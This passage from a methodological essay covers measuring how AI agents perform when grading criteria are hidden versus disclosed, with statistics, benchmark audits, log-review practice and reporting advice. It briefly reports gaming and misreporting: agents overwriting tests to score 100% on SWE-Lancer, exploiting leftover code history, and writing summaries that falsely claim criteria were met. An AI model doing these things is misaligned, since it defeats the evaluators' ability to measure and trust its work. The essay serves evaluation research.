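| **Fails when undisclosed** | 64 | 58 |

The agent passes 78 tasks (39%) without the criteria and 134 (67%) with them. The gain is (64 − 8)/200, or 28 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

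0.28 ± 1.96 × √(64 + 8 − (64 − 8)²/200) / 200

which runs from about 21 to 35 points. Using the same tasks twice makes the estimate more precise. If the tester had used a different set of 200 tasks for each condition and got the same two pass rates, the interval would run from 19 to 37.

Disclosure may have distracted the agent on the eight tasks it passed only without the criteria, or the agent may have passed them the first time by luck. The tester can distinguish these explanations by running each task several times in each condition, replacing each pass or fail with a pass rate, and averaging the differences across tasks. If half the variance in the single-run differences came from luck, five runs per condition would narrow the interval to about 22 to 34 points. Even unlimited runs would leave a margin of about five points, because the 200 tasks are only a sample of the tasks the tester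 cares about.

The interval is wider when tasks are clustered by project. Suppose the tasks come from 20 software projects, ten tasks from each, and gains within a project correlate at 0.2 because its tasks share the same unwritten conventions. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the single-run interval widens to about 16 to 40 points. Adding projects would narrow the interval much more than adding runs.

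Real experiments of this kind give similarly wide intervals. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them from the client's first request, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% with the complete requirements. The gain from questioning the client to having the complete requirements was 26 points, with an interval of 14 to 37.

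A tight token limit could also make the gain from disclosure look too large, because it could cut off more of the undisclosed runs. *AM-Bench* (2026), which ran tasks three times under each of seven information conditions, found that agents used more tokens on average in every under-specified condition than with full information.

### Scoring each criterion separately

If the grader records each criterion separately, the tester can solve the earlier formula for the chance that the agent identifies and pursues it:

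q = (p − b) / (a − b)

The original condition gives p and the disclosed condition gives a, which were 69.5% and 95% for agent A. If b, the chance of meeting the criterion by accident, is 0.1, then q is 0.70. If b is 0.3, q is 0.61, so even a rough estimate of b is useful. The result depends on assuming that disclosure tells the agent the goal without teaching it the method.

Separate scores also show where the gain comes from. If most of the 28 points came from one arbitrary file name, the tester should fix that task rather than draw conclusions about the agent's judgement. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components and a separate model-based judge for each aspect of a task. Its guide also suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

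### Asking the agent what it expects to be scored on

Pass rates don't show whether an agent had a criterion in mind. A tester can ask the agent, for example by having it list up to five things it expects the grader to check. Without a limit, an agent could list 40 things and hit most criteria by chance. A judge can then match the guesses to the real criteria, as psychologists do when they measure job candidates' ability to identify criteria (ATIC).

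The question may change the agent's behaviour. An agent that has been thinking only about the export function learns from the question that the scoring might cover something else, and may go back and read the contributors' page. If the tester waits to ask until the work is finished, the agent may base its answer on what it happened to do.

Copying the run avoids both problems. The tester lets the agent explore, stops it before its first edit, and makes two copies of the run. One copy answers the question, and the other finishes the work without seeing the question. Li and colleagues did much the same because "an evaluation question may itself reveal a missing requirement". A third copy could answer the question and then do the work, which would show how much the question changes the result.

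Li and colleagues asked 512 questions about specific requirements across the 100 tasks. Depending on the model, the code passed the relevant tests for 86–91% of the requirements that the model explained correctly and 34–68% of those it got wrong. For 6–8% of all requirements, the explanation was correct but the code failed. In one clear failure of execution, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error while a valid empty history should not, but its program converted an invalid input into a valid empty list and reported no error.

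A correct answer is weaker evidence that the agent would have thought of the criterion unprompted. Maloo found that models could explain a concept when asked directly and still fail to apply it where it was needed. If an agent names the changelog when asked, leaves it out of its work, and updates it when told to, it probably didn't think of the changelog or didn't consider it important. If it also fails when told to update it, the problem is probably execution.

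### Checking that someone could find the criterion

The 17-point gap between the notice and full disclosure reflects both criteria that agents could have found by searching better and criteria they could not have guessed. To separate the two, the tester has to decide which criteria an agent could reasonably find, preferably before seeing any results.

One check is to have someone write a rubric without seeing the real one. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) had a language model do this from task descriptions alone. Its rubrics captured the expected behaviour in a set of simulated app tasks, such as ordering everything on a shopping list. They did badly on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, because they rewarded doing what the user asked, when the right response is often to refuse. But a customer-service agent can also consult a policy, so the rubric writer should see everything the agent can inspect.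 Otherwise, the check will label some criteria as impossible to infer when the agent could have discovered them.

Yao and colleagues use a different rule: they treat an unstated requirement as inferable if most models implement it without being told. This takes little work to apply and avoids arguments about what is obvious. But a requirement that most models overlook would count as unfair even if every experienced engineer would notice it.

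People's results on the same tasks can settle such cases, as long as they get exactly the same instructions as the agent. Even a short conversation with the tester about what matters would reveal criteria to them. Each person should do a given task either with the criteria or without them, not both. Suppose people pass 30 of 50 attempts without the criteria and 40 of 50 with them. The gain is 20 points, but its interval runs from roughly 2 to 38, which is too wide to tell whether people are better than the agent at working out what is wanted. Human baselines are therefore more useful for showing that a criterion can be discovered than for measuring the gap precisely.

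The disclosed condition has to follow Anthropic's 2026 rule that the task description make clear everything the grader checks, whether or not published benchmarks always should. Anthropic judges a task by whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a piece of work and could pass the task themselves. It also recommends a reference solution that passes every grader, but this shows only that the task is solvable, since the solution's writer may have known the criteria.

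Explicit instructions can still be wrong. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's time-horizon tests that asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed ambiguous tasks and overly strict grading, and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. The overall increase doesn't show how much each change contributed.

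### Reading the logs

Logs of what an agent read, tried and wrote can help explain a gap. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing such logs. Their audit of τ-Bench Airline found faults in half its tasks.

1. **Define a validity target.** The target might be whether the score reflects ability, whether the ability carries over to real use, or whether the agent did anything unsafe. This determines how much proof the tester needs. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, but estimating how often it overlooks a criterion requires low rates of both missed cases and false alarms.
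2. **Confirm that the essential information is there.** A reviewer can't judge whether an agent ignored a rule without seeing all the instructions it received.
3. **Get reliable labels that people have checked.** The analyst starts with a broad question, reads examples, and narrows it into a rubric. People then check the labels, preferably on logs that nobody used to write the rubric.
4. **Quantify the link between labels and outcomes.** The first step is to compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. Without an experiment, the analyst should avoid claiming that the behaviour caused the result.

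Logs can't replace the disclosed condition. Suppose agents update the changelog in 80% of runs where they open the contributors' page and 20% of runs where they don't. Reading the page may have caused the difference, or careful agents may be more likely both to read the page and to update the changelog. Adding the page's rule to the prompt would test the first explanation.

Critics object that log analysis is expensive and relies on language models that make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the original task, and that testers often learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. Their reply seems right when the aim is to find a broken task. But if someone will use the measured rate of a behaviour in a safety decision, the tester also needs to report how often the reviewing model was wrong.

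When CAISI searched for cheating, it started with reviewing models that flagged too many cases, because people could discard false alarms but would never see cases the models had missed. It combined the judgements of several models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules. The models also did better when CAISI told them whether the run had succeeded, what the intended solution was, and what did and didn't count as cheating.

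This advice needs one exception for hidden criteria. A reviewer checking whether the agent met a criterion should see the rubric, but a reviewer judging whether the agent could have found the criterion should not, to avoid hindsight bias.

CAISI also rewrote its prompts to state all the rules it meant to enforce, and only those. An old CVE-Bench prompt barred agents from looking up further details of the software flaw they had to exploit, though CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the software's source code. The new prompt explicitly allows this but forbids looking up analyses or attack code. It also states that an agent must cause the required damage through the flaw described. The clearer rules reduced false alarms from the reviewing models.

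### Checking the task and the grader

A gap between conditions means little if the grader is unreliable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist with two main parts. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means a passing grade indicates success.

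To check task validity, a tester confirms that the prompt states which versions of the tools to use, that nothing is left over from earlier tasks, and that agents can't reach the answers. The tester should also run an automatic solver to show that each task is possible, and investigate strange results, such as an agent that fails only the easy tasks. The checks on outcomes depend on the grader. A grader that compares text should accept equivalent wording. If the grader runs code, the tester should know how good its tests are, and if it is a language model, the tester should have evidence that it agrees with people.

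Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, because the right outcome for those tasks was to leave the database unchanged. Agents could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the tests. OSWorld, which tests computer use, had the opposite problem. Websites had changed since its release, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

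The do-nothing agent is also an easy way to learn about b. If it passes 38% of tasks, some of the credit a real agent gets in the undisclosed condition probably doesn't come from working out how it would be scored.

Judging errors can hide part of the gain from disclosing the criteria. If a judge fails 10% of good work and passes 10% of bad work in both conditions, a true gain of 28 points is measured as 22.4. Errors that differ between conditions are worse. An agent that knows the criteria may write a summary claiming to have met them, and if the judge believes it, the measured gain will be too large. Hiding the condition from the judge and removing such summaries where possible should reduce this error.

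Rewriting a rubric with a language model can make model judges agree less with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), having a model expand the criteria reduced agreement by 15–20%, while adding short examples to the criteria improved it by 3–4%.

Evaluators also need to check for weak tests in both conditions. Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks broke a task requirement. Their full audit examines every attempt, while a cheaper version examines a random sample in depth and reruns the resulting tests on all other attempts at the same tasks. On three of the benchmarks, the cheaper version found 72.4% of the failures that the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost.

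### Costs, leaks and reporting

The full design takes 4,000 runs, with 200 tasks, four conditions and five runs of each task per condition. At SWE-Clar's average cost per task, that would be about $400 for GPT-5.6 Luna, $22,000 for GPT-6 Astra and $44,000 for Claude Fable 5.1, excluding judges and human baselines. Running each task once in the original condition and once in the disclosed condition would cost a tenth as much. A sensible compromise is to run those two conditions on every task and the padding and notice conditions on a subset.

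Leaks can shrink the gap by raising the undisclosed score. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by examining the code history left by earlier attempts. If the tester doesn't reset the environment, an agent in an undisclosed run could likewise read the criteria left by an earlier disclosed run. Background files can also contain hints. Maloo had to rewrite a contract review that described certain terms as "Surprisingly loose", since noticing that they were loose was part of the task. Publishing the criteria lets future models memorise them. Keeping some tasks private delays this but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

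A report should give both pass rates, the number of tasks that changed in each direction, and the results for each criterion. It should also state the exact instructions, the scaffold and token limit, the number of runs, the judge's error rate, and how the tester decided which criteria were discoverable. CAISI recommends sharing logs, or at least the test configuration when the logs must stay private. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and it learned only from other evaluators' posted logs that they ran it offline.
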